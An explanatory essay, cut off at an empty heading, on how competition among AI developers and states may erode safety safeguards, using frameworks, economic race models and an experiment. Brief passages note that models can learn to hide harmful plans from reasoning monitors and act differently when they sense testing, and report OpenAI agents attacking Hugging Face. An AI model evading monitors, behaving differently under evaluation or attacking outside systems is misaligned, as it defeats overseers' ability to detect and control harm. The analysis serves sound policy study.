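# Which AI Safeguards Competition Erodes First

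## What counts as an AI safeguard, and when has one eroded?

An AI safeguard is any practice, commitment or rule meant to reduce the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about making nerve agents, a company's habit of testing a model before selling it, and a law that requires the company to report accidents. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, write many of these rules for themselves while competing for customers, investors and staff. Governments write the rest while considering what other governments are doing.

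Competitive pressure is the loss that a developer or state expects if it moves more slowly or spends more than its rivals. Many people worry that this pressure erodes safeguards. It is unlikely to affect all of them equally, since some take a developer months and others take almost no time or money.

### Safeguards through a model's life

Some safeguards, such as alignment research, begin before a model exists. Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it looks for ways to help people judge answers too complicated to check unaided. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence backed by the British government, these methods have limited reliability so far, and the public does not know how much developers use them to train their best models.

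Developers train a model on enormous quantities of text and images, then adjust its behaviour. They can remove dangerous material from the data beforehand. A model that has never seen virology papers, for example, is less useful to somebody planning harm with a virus. Developers can also write attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them, which is called adversarial training. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) points to a commercial difficulty. Many customers pay for strong coding ability, which attackers also need to break into computers, so a developer that holds back hacking skill may also lose the coding ability it sells.

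Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it before the public sees it, often comes next. The simplest safeguard at this stage is the sandbox, a closed environment in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering questions) cannot post to the internet or alter files outside its workspace. Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works, looking for harmful plans. But a sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that require it to act outside the sandbox, and a model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning if its developer trains it against the monitor.

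Before release, developers run evaluations (tests for particular dangerous abilities) and hire red teams to attack the model and find what the standard tests miss. They may also stage the release, giving a small group access first so that they can change their plans if something goes wrong.

Once the public is using the model, developers rely largely on misuse classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Developers also check the identity of some users and close the accounts of people they catch committing crimes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they take extra computing power and that some attacks get through.

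None of these safeguards is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, get past a model's safeguards about half the time. Developers therefore stack safeguards in layers, so that one catches what another misses. This is sensible, but it makes erosion harder to study. A company can weaken one layer and see no harm for a long time because the others still catch failures, so the absence of an accident is weak evidence that every layer is intact.

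### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required protections. It consists mainly of conditional promises, such as a promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. The level of ability that triggers a promise is called the capability threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers committed to publishing such frameworks. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had one, more than double the number at the start of that year.

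OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that are typical of such frameworks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards and security controls in place for it. If a model could open new routes to severe harm, it is "Critical", and OpenAI promises to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model until the required protections are in place.

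Other companies attach different consequences to their highest risk levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares versions of the frameworks in which Meta would stop development at its highest level, whereas Nvidia would carry out a detailed risk assessment and seek an independent committee's approval. xAI and the start-up Magic base their thresholds on benchmark scores, while most others rely more on judgement. Readers therefore can't infer much about what a company has promised just from knowing that it has a framework.

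It is also not always clear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similarly added protections related to biological weapons in 2025 because their tests could not rule out the danger. This approach is cautious as long as developers apply the protections when in doubt, but it leaves each developer to decide whether its own model needs them.

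Outsiders, meaning people who may be harmed by a system but are neither its customers nor its developer, learn about its safeguards mainly through the system card. In this document, the developer reports the model's safety tests and protections, usually with some account of how it trained the model and where the model falls short. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Before that, an internal advisory group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The system card is both a safeguard and the main public evidence about most of the others, so a less detailed card makes it harder to tell what else has changed.

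METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists periodic revision among the elements the policies share. A developer therefore does not violate its framework merely by revising it, and to tell whether a safeguard has eroded, the reader has to look at what the revision removed.

Laws have begun to cover safeguards that were once voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents, and the EU's AI Act has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. OpenAI (2026) responded in May by publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices match these requirements. The company explains there that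 its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI therefore has one document that addresses legal requirements and another that it can revise as its practices evolve, and a change to one need not appear in the other.

### Companies, states and the "race to the bottom"

Competition between companies and competition between states both affect these safeguards, and writers often conflate them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks, including competition by "AI developers or state-like actors" that leads to the release of unsafe systems. The experts gave this risk a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years if organisations and governments added no further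 protections. This estimate is the panel's judgment and cannot be checked against observed frequencies. It also combines the two kinds of competition, which work differently. A company that falls behind loses customers and investment, and the safeguards it can weaken are mostly its own. A state fears losing industry or military advantage, and it can weaken laws or the work of its public institutes.

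The phrase "race to the bottom" long predates AI. It comes from the claim that states competing for business lower their standards to attract or keep it. Louis Brandeis (1933) gave the classic account in his dissent in a US Supreme Court case about a tax on chain stores, where he wrote that the race "was one not of diligence but of laxity." An American company needs a charter from some state, and for most of the nineteenth century states limited how large a chartered company could grow. New York's limit was $5 million in the 1880s. New Jersey offered looser terms, and companies began to take their charters there. New York abolished its limit in 1890, but companies kept leaving. In 1892 it gave General Electric a special charter modelled on New Jersey's law because the company would otherwise have gone there. The state loosened its general law later that year and again in 1901. By 1904 all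 seven of the largest trusts held New Jersey charters.

He also said that the big industrial states still thought the limits desirable, but gave them up because they had concluded that insisting on them was futile while companies could incorporate elsewhere. That motive matters for any later use of the phrase. A legislature that drops a rule because it has come to think the rule is bad is not in a race, even if its neighbours drop the same rule in the same year.

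Brandeis was defending a tax when he told this story, and scholars have argued ever since about how general it is. Some argue that competition between states lowers standards and others that it raises them, while the title of a 2025 law article, *The Race to the Middle*, names a third possibility. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance, and sets out two conditions for a race. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. The paper finds that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More often, political pressure within each jurisdiction produces different rules, and where rules do converge, the cause is usually deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

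Scholars dispute even the famous case. Delaware later replaced New Jersey as the favourite home of large companies, but Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which can take over any issue that grows big enough. Swire, by contrast, defends a version of the race-to-the-bottom argument in environmental law. He expects that competition among American states would produce significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards. If he is right, races may be rarely observed partly because national law limits how far states can lower their standards.

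The two conditions also apply to AI companies, with some changes. Customers, investors or researchers, rather than firms looking for a charter, are now the ones who move. The developer is now the rule-maker, and it must be changing its safeguards to stop them leaving for another developer. Brandeis's point about motive also applies, since a developer that drops a test because the test was useless looks the same from outside as one that drops it because a rival skipped it.

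Other parts of the analogy fail. Companies went to New Jersey because its rules were lax, but few people choose a chatbot because its safeguards are weak. They want one that is better, cheaper or available sooner, so competition threatens a safeguard only to the extent that it makes the product worse, more expensive or slower to release. A state also has to change its laws in public, whereas a company can change an internal practice without telling anyone. And New York survived the loss of its charter fees, but a small developer might not survive the loss of its customers.

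The AI case looks worse than the charter case, and rather like pollution, because a developer that weakens a safeguard keeps the savings and passes much of the danger to other people. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for addressing them.

Competition between states over AI does not always fit the old pattern either. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts how France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models and then, about 18 months later, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had appeared, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, had warned that compliance costs could kill it. In this account, France feared that a national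 company would fail against foreign rivals, a competitive motive that did not depend on anyone relocating.

### The forms of erosion

A safeguard erodes when somebody repeals, narrows, postpones or attaches conditions to it, leaves it without funds, or fails to carry it out.

| Form | What happens | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The developer or government drops the safeguard | Old and new texts |
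| Narrowing | The safeguard covers fewer models, dangers or people | Old and new texts |
| Postponement | The safeguard will apply, but later than planned | Dates in laws and policies |
| Added condition | The safeguard applies only if something else is true | Exceptions in the text |
| Lack of funds | The safeguard stays on paper while staff, money or computing power go elsewhere | Budgets and staffing |
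| Non-compliance | The rule stands and those it binds do not follow it | Audits, leaks, missing documents |

Real cases don't always fit the table neatly. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in the first half of 2025, which resembles a repeal, but the directive had never taken effect. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that year and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. The name change proves little, but the smaller remit is clearly a narrowing. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, AI companies signed a voluntary accord to protect elections. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody replaced it at the next conference. It seems right to count a lapse like this with the repeals because the commitment is gone, although the signatories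 had never promised more than a year.

Erosion can be hardest to judge when a developer adds conditions to a promise. A competitor clause, for example, lets a developer lower its protections if a rival has a similar model with weaker ones. Adding the clause doesn't immediately change any protections, but it makes the promise weaker when competition is fiercest.

Removing a safeguard can improve protection, as when a developer replaces a clumsy filter with a better one that does the same job. Anyone counting removed safeguards therefore has to check what replaced them.

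### Safeguards that stay the same while models improve

A safeguard can erode without anyone repealing or narrowing it if the models it is meant to contain become more capable. Suppose a company builds a sandbox for a model that can write short programs, and two years later puts a model that can find unknown flaws in software into the same sandbox. The company is now less safe than it was. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, after its agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, links the growing capability of OpenAI's models to growing risk from developing and testing them. It describes urgent work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

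Evaluations can similarly become less informative, even if a developer runs the same ones it ran two years ago, in full and on time. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. Models have also become more likely to recognise that they are being tested and to behave differently when they do.

A safeguard that has fallen behind the danger is different from one that has eroded, and the distinction is useful because erosion is easier to show. Erosion can be seen by comparing a safeguard with its own past. Showing that a safeguard has fallen behind requires a judgement about how dangerous the newer models are, and experts disagree about that. Capability thresholds are meant to keep safeguards from falling behind by making protections rise as abilities do. Weakening a threshold can therefore do more damage than the change in wording suggests,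 because the harm arrives only with the next model.

### Promise and practice

A developer's written commitments can change without its practices changing, and the reverse is also true. A developer may weaken its public policy by deleting a commitment to test for some danger, yet keep testing because its engineers find the results useful. Another may keep the commitment but rush the tests, which weakens protection without leaving a public trace.

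There is therefore better evidence about what companies write than about what they do. Anyone can compare two versions of a framework, but few people have the access needed to check whether a company followed either one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, in part because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. It also cites a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A list of known erosions will so overrepresent changes in text relative to changes in conduct, and a company that honestly revises its promises can look worse than one that ignores them.

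Vague wording also makes erosion harder to identify, because nobody can show that a protection fell short if the developer never specified how good it had to be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the 2025 version with extending its coverage to the risk that a misaligned model causes harm during internal deployment. But the sections on safeguards do not specify how much assurance the protections must provide, and the commentary concludes that the document is not much of a commitment.

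## Why would competition cut some safeguards and spare others?

Where a safety framework leaves the required protection vague, the developer has to decide for each model how much protection to pay for. Suppose it decides on profit alone. It will then keep a safeguard if

private benefit ≥ direct cost + (weeks of delay × cost of a week).

The private benefit is what the company itself gains: sales to customers who value the safeguard, damages it avoids paying, and avoided losses of its own, such as the theft of its model. The direct cost covers staff, computing power and outside contractors. The last term is what the company loses by releasing later.

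Competition mainly makes delay more expensive. A company without rivals that releases six weeks late still makes most of its sales, only later. If it has rivals, some of its customers will sign up elsewhere and stay there. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early lead in AI might last. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, and customers who have arranged their work around one system find it hard to switch. The strength of these effects is less clear. Choi and colleagues cite work suggesting that the advantage from user data is weaker where learning quickly levels off.

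The left-hand side of the condition includes the benefit to outsiders only if somebody would make the company pay for harming them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure and notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, a developer is considering two safeguards. The first is a test by outside specialists, which costs $5 million, takes six weeks and prevents $500 million of expected harm. The developer would have to pay for only $25 million of that harm. The second is a filter that stops the model from giving wrong answers to business customers. It costs $10 million, causes no delay and brings in $30 million of sales.

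| Safeguard | Private benefit | Cost if a week costs $2m | Cost if a week costs $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test | $25m | $17m (company keeps it) | $65m (company cuts it) |
| Reliability filter | $30m | $10m (company keeps it) | $10m (company keeps it) |

The danger and the company's attitude to safety are the same in both columns. The only difference is that rivals have made waiting more expensive. The test's benefit exceeds its direct cost by $20 million, and running it takes six weeks, so it breaks even if each week of delay costs about $3.3 million.

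Cutting the test is a bad trade for society. The test would have prevented $500 million of harm for $65 million, and part of that $65 million is sales that go to a rival, which are not a loss to society. Customers also lose something by waiting six weeks for a better product, but that loss would have to exceed $435 million for cutting the test to benefit society.

The company also has options short of dropping the test, such as shortening it. If the specialists could do the same job in two weeks, the total cost at $10 million a week would be $25 million, and the company would be indifferent between running the test and dropping it. A manager under pressure is therefore likely to ask for a faster test before asking to drop it. Whether this is harmless depends on how much the specialists miss when they hurry, which the manager may not find out.

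Competition can also raise the private benefit of a safeguard. A business customer who dislikes wrong answers can switch to another developer in a competitive market, but under a monopoly can only go without. The filter might then be worth more than $30 million in sales. The argument therefore implies that competition favours the kinds of safety that buyers notice and want, and works against kinds that take time and mostly protect other people.

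The condition leaves out the developer's own values. A founder who would be horrified to harm strangers may keep the test even if it costs $10 million a week. The company can bear the loss for as long as its investors tolerate it, and a rich company can afford it for longer than a poor one. So a company that keeps an unprofitable safeguard has not refuted the condition, at least until the losses become large.

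### Work that nobody can measure

Unlike the imaginary company, a real developer does not know what each safeguard is worth. It can estimate what it loses by releasing late, but it has little idea how much harm a test prevents, because it cannot observe accidents that did not happen.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of an employee's work. In a simple version of their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, putting *m* into a task the employer can measure and *u* into one it can measure badly or not at all. Pay rises by *a* for each unit of *m* and by *b* for each unit of *u*. The employee finds both tasks equally tiring, so the personal cost depends only on the total effort, and the employee's payoff is

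*a·m + b·u − C(m + u)*.

Moving one unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one changes pay by *a − b* and leaves everything else the same. If *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, the employee should put all their effort into the measured task. The usual example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so stops teaching anything the test leaves out.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs two tasks done may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure one of them perfectly, because rewarding the measured task would draw effort away from the other. This works only if employees will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as many people will.

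Release dates, revenue and benchmark scores are easy to measure. The quality of a safety investigation that found nothing is much harder to measure, since a careful investigation of a safe model and a careless investigation of a dangerous one can produce the same report. Investors and customers compare AI developers by the measurable work, so competition raises the reward for it. A safeguard can therefore erode even if it delays nothing and its budget stays the same, because the best engineers move to the next launch.

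The same problem arises inside safety work. A team that gets its chatbot to refuse fewer harmless questions can show managers the decline on a chart, while a team working on how to control models that do not exist yet has no similar measure of its progress.

This argument is weaker than the original in one respect. Holmström and Milgrom's employer wants both tasks done and suffers when one is neglected. Investors in an AI developer may not care much about harm to outsiders, and if they don't, better measurement would not help, because they never wanted the neglected work done. The difficulty of measuring safety work explains why a company might neglect work that is in its own interest, but we still need the gap between private and social benefit to explain why it would neglect work that protects outsiders.

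### When the harm is larger than the company

A court can close some of this gap by making a developer pay damages. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and this limit matters most for the largest harms. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if its assets could not cover the harm it might cause.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets faces a one per cent chance of a data breach that would do $1 billion of harm, and a one per cent chance of helping somebody start a pandemic that would do $2 trillion of harm. A court could make it pay for the whole breach, so its expected bill for the breach is $10 million, the same as the expected harm. The expected harm from the pandemic is $20 billion, but the company can lose only its assets, so its expected bill is $200 million, or one per cent of the expected harm. A $300 million safeguard that removed the pandemic risk would be well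 worth the money to society, but a company that looked only at its own bill would refuse it.

A company cannot pay more than its assets, so once a harm exceeds them, making it ten times larger does not increase what the company pays. Stricter rules on who is at fault would not help either, because the company would already lose everything. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit if insurers were willing to sell enough of it.

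A developer should not necessarily pay for all the harm it causes. In the model by Choi and colleagues, an unsafe release does harm *D* to society, of which the company pays *L*. A safe release earns the company a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of *C*, which the company cannot capture. They begin with a single company and show that its incentives match society's when *L = D/(1 + C)*. If consumers gain as much as the company does, for example, it should pay for half the harm. A company that paid for all the harm but received only half the benefit would be too cautious.

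Under this rule, the five per cent share in the outside test example would be right only if consumers gained 19 times as much as the company. The right payment for the pandemic might be a trillion dollars, which no court could collect from a company with $20 billion.

### What race models add

So far we have assumed that a week's delay sets a developer back by a fixed amount. The setback actually depends on how fast rivals move, and they are making the same calculation. Race models are attempts to work out what every developer will do when each one's best choice depends on the others' choices.

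Many later models descend from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on that model, sets out its assumptions. Safety precautions slow a team down, the team with the highest score wins, and a disaster may follow if the winner was careless. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

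If enmity (*e*) is zero, a team is equally happy whoever wins, so it has no reason to take risks. When *e* is one, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster and will accept considerable danger to avoid losing. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that adding teams and increasing enmity can both raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, which suggests that openness between developers may not calm a race.

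Teams in this model cut corners even though a disaster would harm all of them. So a race can erode safeguards even if developers would be among the victims. Each team weighs the risk to itself against its own chance of winning, and ignores that its extra speed makes the others less safe and less likely to win.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe upon reaching AGI rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects a loss on average if any of them succeeds. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026),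 her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but whether they raise or lower the risk also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same cut-off. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make a race between few firms safer because each firm can then invest in safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with two or three developers.

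*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same economists, reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete by doing something unsafe that destroys them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes everyone less reckless. Whether more competitors increase or reduce recklessness therefore depends on the details of the race, so it seems unwise to predict much from the number of AI developers alone.

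The models differ less on the prize for being first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this prize from the other reason for haste, which is that each developer counts only its own share of the risk it creates. These two forces roughly match the two sides of the keep-or-cut condition. The prize increases what a developer loses by delaying, and the developer's private benefit from a safeguard leaves out the risk it doesn't count.

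Gan imagines three developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90 per cent of the difference in risk between the two cases. If that probability is 25 per cent, it eliminates 69 per cent. The contest's share depends on the order of removal, and averaged over both orders it is 65 and 44 per cent, respectively.

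These numbers describe an imaginary scenario, and the contest's large role in them is partly a result of how Gan set up the model. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into making AI models more capable, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them choose this. The contest therefore accounts for all the haste that the other forces do not. The model also holds spending on safety fixed, so its results apply to safeguards that take time, but much less to those that cost money.

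Competing firms can sometimes pause instead of racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, with the risk of disaster beginning once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of what is known to be safe. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone), two equally advanced firms both pause while they are only a little beyond the safe level, but race if they are further beyond it. The model assumes that each extra step into danger adds no more risk than the step before, and possibly less, so a firm that is already far past the safe level may have little to gain by stopping.

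### When firms wait for a rival's mistake

Competition may also make firms wait. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms can each release a product now or test it privately and release it later. A release reveals whether the product is safe, while a private test finds a flaw only some of the time. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its product is safe. But the two products are likely to share flaws, since developers build their models in similar ways, so a firm that waits can learn about its own product from its rival's release.

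Suppose first that private tests are perfect. The firms then learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn by testing. If an untested release would lose money on average, their combined earnings are highest when both wait. Whether they do wait depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, an accident costs a firm 4.5 times what it earns from a safe product in one period, and the two products' flaws are moderately correlated (0.5). The expected loss from an untested release is then 0.1 times one period's earnings from a safe product.

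- If the first firm keeps 70 per cent of the market, the gain from getting there first is about 0.14. Both firms release at once, whatever they expect the other to do.
- If it keeps 60 per cent, the gain is about 0.07. A firm now prefers to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Both patterns are stable, and Choi and colleagues call the bad one a race driven by the fear of missing out.
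- If it keeps 55 per cent, the gain is under 0.04, and both firms wait.

In the middle case, both firms could drop a safeguard without any change in technology or money, if each became convinced that the other was about to drop it.

If private tests are poor and the two products share all their flaws, a rival's release becomes the best available test. Each firm would like the other to go first, because it can then learn from that release without releasing its own product. Choi and colleagues find that fewer firms may then release early than would maximise their joint profit. More generally, as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from rushing to waiting too long. Once the chance is high enough, no firm would release early even if they could coordinate.

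A developer that delays a release may be watching what happens to another developer, so a delay is not always evidence of a strong safeguard. Competition can also slow a release. The keep-or-cut condition would not account for this if we always treated a week of delay as a loss, because the week sometimes brings useful information.

But the information has to arrive in time, and the damage has to be survivable. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one bad period without causing further harm. This is plausible for a chatbot that insults customers, but much less so for an AI model that anyone can download, or for an accident that only becomes visible years later. Waiting for a rival's mistake is likely to protect people best against harm that is obvious, quick and fairly small.

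Most of these models treat safety as a single quantity, or as a choice between releasing now and later. They help explain why a week's delay can become very damaging to a company, but we can't use them to predict whether it will drop its outside tests before its content filters. To predict that, we have to return to what a company loses and gains from each safeguard.

### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

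The models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to see how they would play such a race for money. The main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each player acted as a company and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 to the opponent's 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

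Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups. A winner who had chosen it half of the time faced half that risk.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not play more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices. The average share of Unsafe choices was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in both of the others. One caption in the paper gives the opposite order, but the summary statistics and regressions both support the order given here. The difference between the 10 per cent group and the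 others is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later, and 67 of its 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group.

The size of the risk may have mattered so little because the rules of the game made a small lead extremely valuable, as some of the theoretical models do. Against an opponent who always played Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win the whole prize instead of half, at a risk of only 10 per cent in the most dangerous version.

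The paper's title refers to another result, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for it is thin. In one version of the analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version that ignored how these factors interact, the estimate was weakly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for this pattern after their planned tests had failed, so confirming it would require a new experiment.

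A much stronger pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were more than twice as high in the simpler analysis, and the result held in every version that included the opponent's last move. However, this finding also came from the unplanned part of the work, and the researchers warn against reading it as proof of cause and effect.

These results may not apply to companies. The players were individuals competing for £2 over a few minutes, whereas a developer has lawyers, a board, months to think and a reputation to lose. Nobody outside the game could come to harm, so the experiment did not test how people treat outsiders. No group played without a rival, so we cannot tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe in each round.

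Matching a rival's last move is the behavior most worth looking for in real companies because it requires very little calculation. A developer that drops a test after a rival does may have calculated that a week's delay now costs $10 million, or it may just be copying the rival. Some developers' frameworks include competitor clauses that allow this.

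## Which safeguards should go first, and what would refute that?

If developers follow something like the keep-or-cut condition, they would probably give up safeguards in a roughly predictable order. Safeguards that delay a release are likely to go early, because developers lose more by waiting when rivals are strong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes developers responding to a competitor's breakthrough with a quick release of their own, often cutting short planned safety evaluations.

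This prediction assumes that releasing early benefits developers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company entering a market late can use the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until regulators have decided on the rules. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that turns out to be true of AI, a six-week test would put developers at little disadvantage, and they would have no particular reason to cut it.

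Safeguards that customers can't see are also vulnerable to competition, since they don't increase sales. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, where customers can't judge safety directly.

Developers are also likely to neglect safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, including future generations, who, as Askell and colleagues point out, cannot penalise a company.

Competition should push companies to favour safety research that is useful now over research that will take years to become useful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected companies to concentrate on ways of using human feedback that already improve chatbots, and to find more speculative methods less appealing. One such method is "debate", in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge.

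A safeguard should last longer if somebody punishes the developer for dropping it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces reinforce legal liability when a product harms its own users or the harm is small, but provide too little discipline when a catastrophe harms people who don't use the product. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit if developers had to insure against catastrophes.) Developers are also likely to protect their own property, such as model files that a thief could copy, and to keep safeguards that cost almost nothing, since they gain little by dropping them.

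Outside pressure can override the other features. Drug companies value being first to market but still run long trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. The same test could therefore be easy to drop in one industry and hard to drop in another, and a new law could make an AI safeguard erode much later than it otherwise would.

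### Ten safeguards, scored

The table ranks the safeguards using these predictions. Delay scores 0, 2 or 4, and every other feature scores 0, 1 or 2. The first four features add to the total and the last three subtract from it, so a safeguard with a high total should erode early. Delay counts double because competition increases its disadvantages most directly.

| Order | Safeguard | Delays release | Unseen by customers | Protects outsiders | Pays off late | Law, reputation or demand (−) | Protects own assets (−) | Cheap (−) | Total |
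|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Pause commitment | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1= | Outside testing before release | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | Long-term alignment research | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4= | In-house tests for dangerous abilities | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4= | Monitoring of internal deployment | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | Detailed system card | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
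| 7 | Misuse classifier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Security against model theft | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Protections for users at risk of self-harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 10 | Protection against wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

The scores are judgments about a typical large developer, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the row's total. Counting delay once instead of twice would bring alignment research level with the top two and the system card level with the misuse classifier, but would not otherwise change the order.

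Delaney and colleagues used a similar method for research topics, asking how much each would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Their method, the table and the keep-or-cut condition all leave out the values of staff and leaders.

The table predicts only the order in which safeguards erode. If every safeguard grew stronger during fierce competition, competition would be a weaker force than many people fear, but we would learn little about the ranking. The ranking would be wrong if developers under pressure gave up reliability work or security against theft while keeping their outside testers. The emphasis on delay would be wrong if those developers cut quick safeguards as readily as otherwise similar slow ones.

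### When the features conflict

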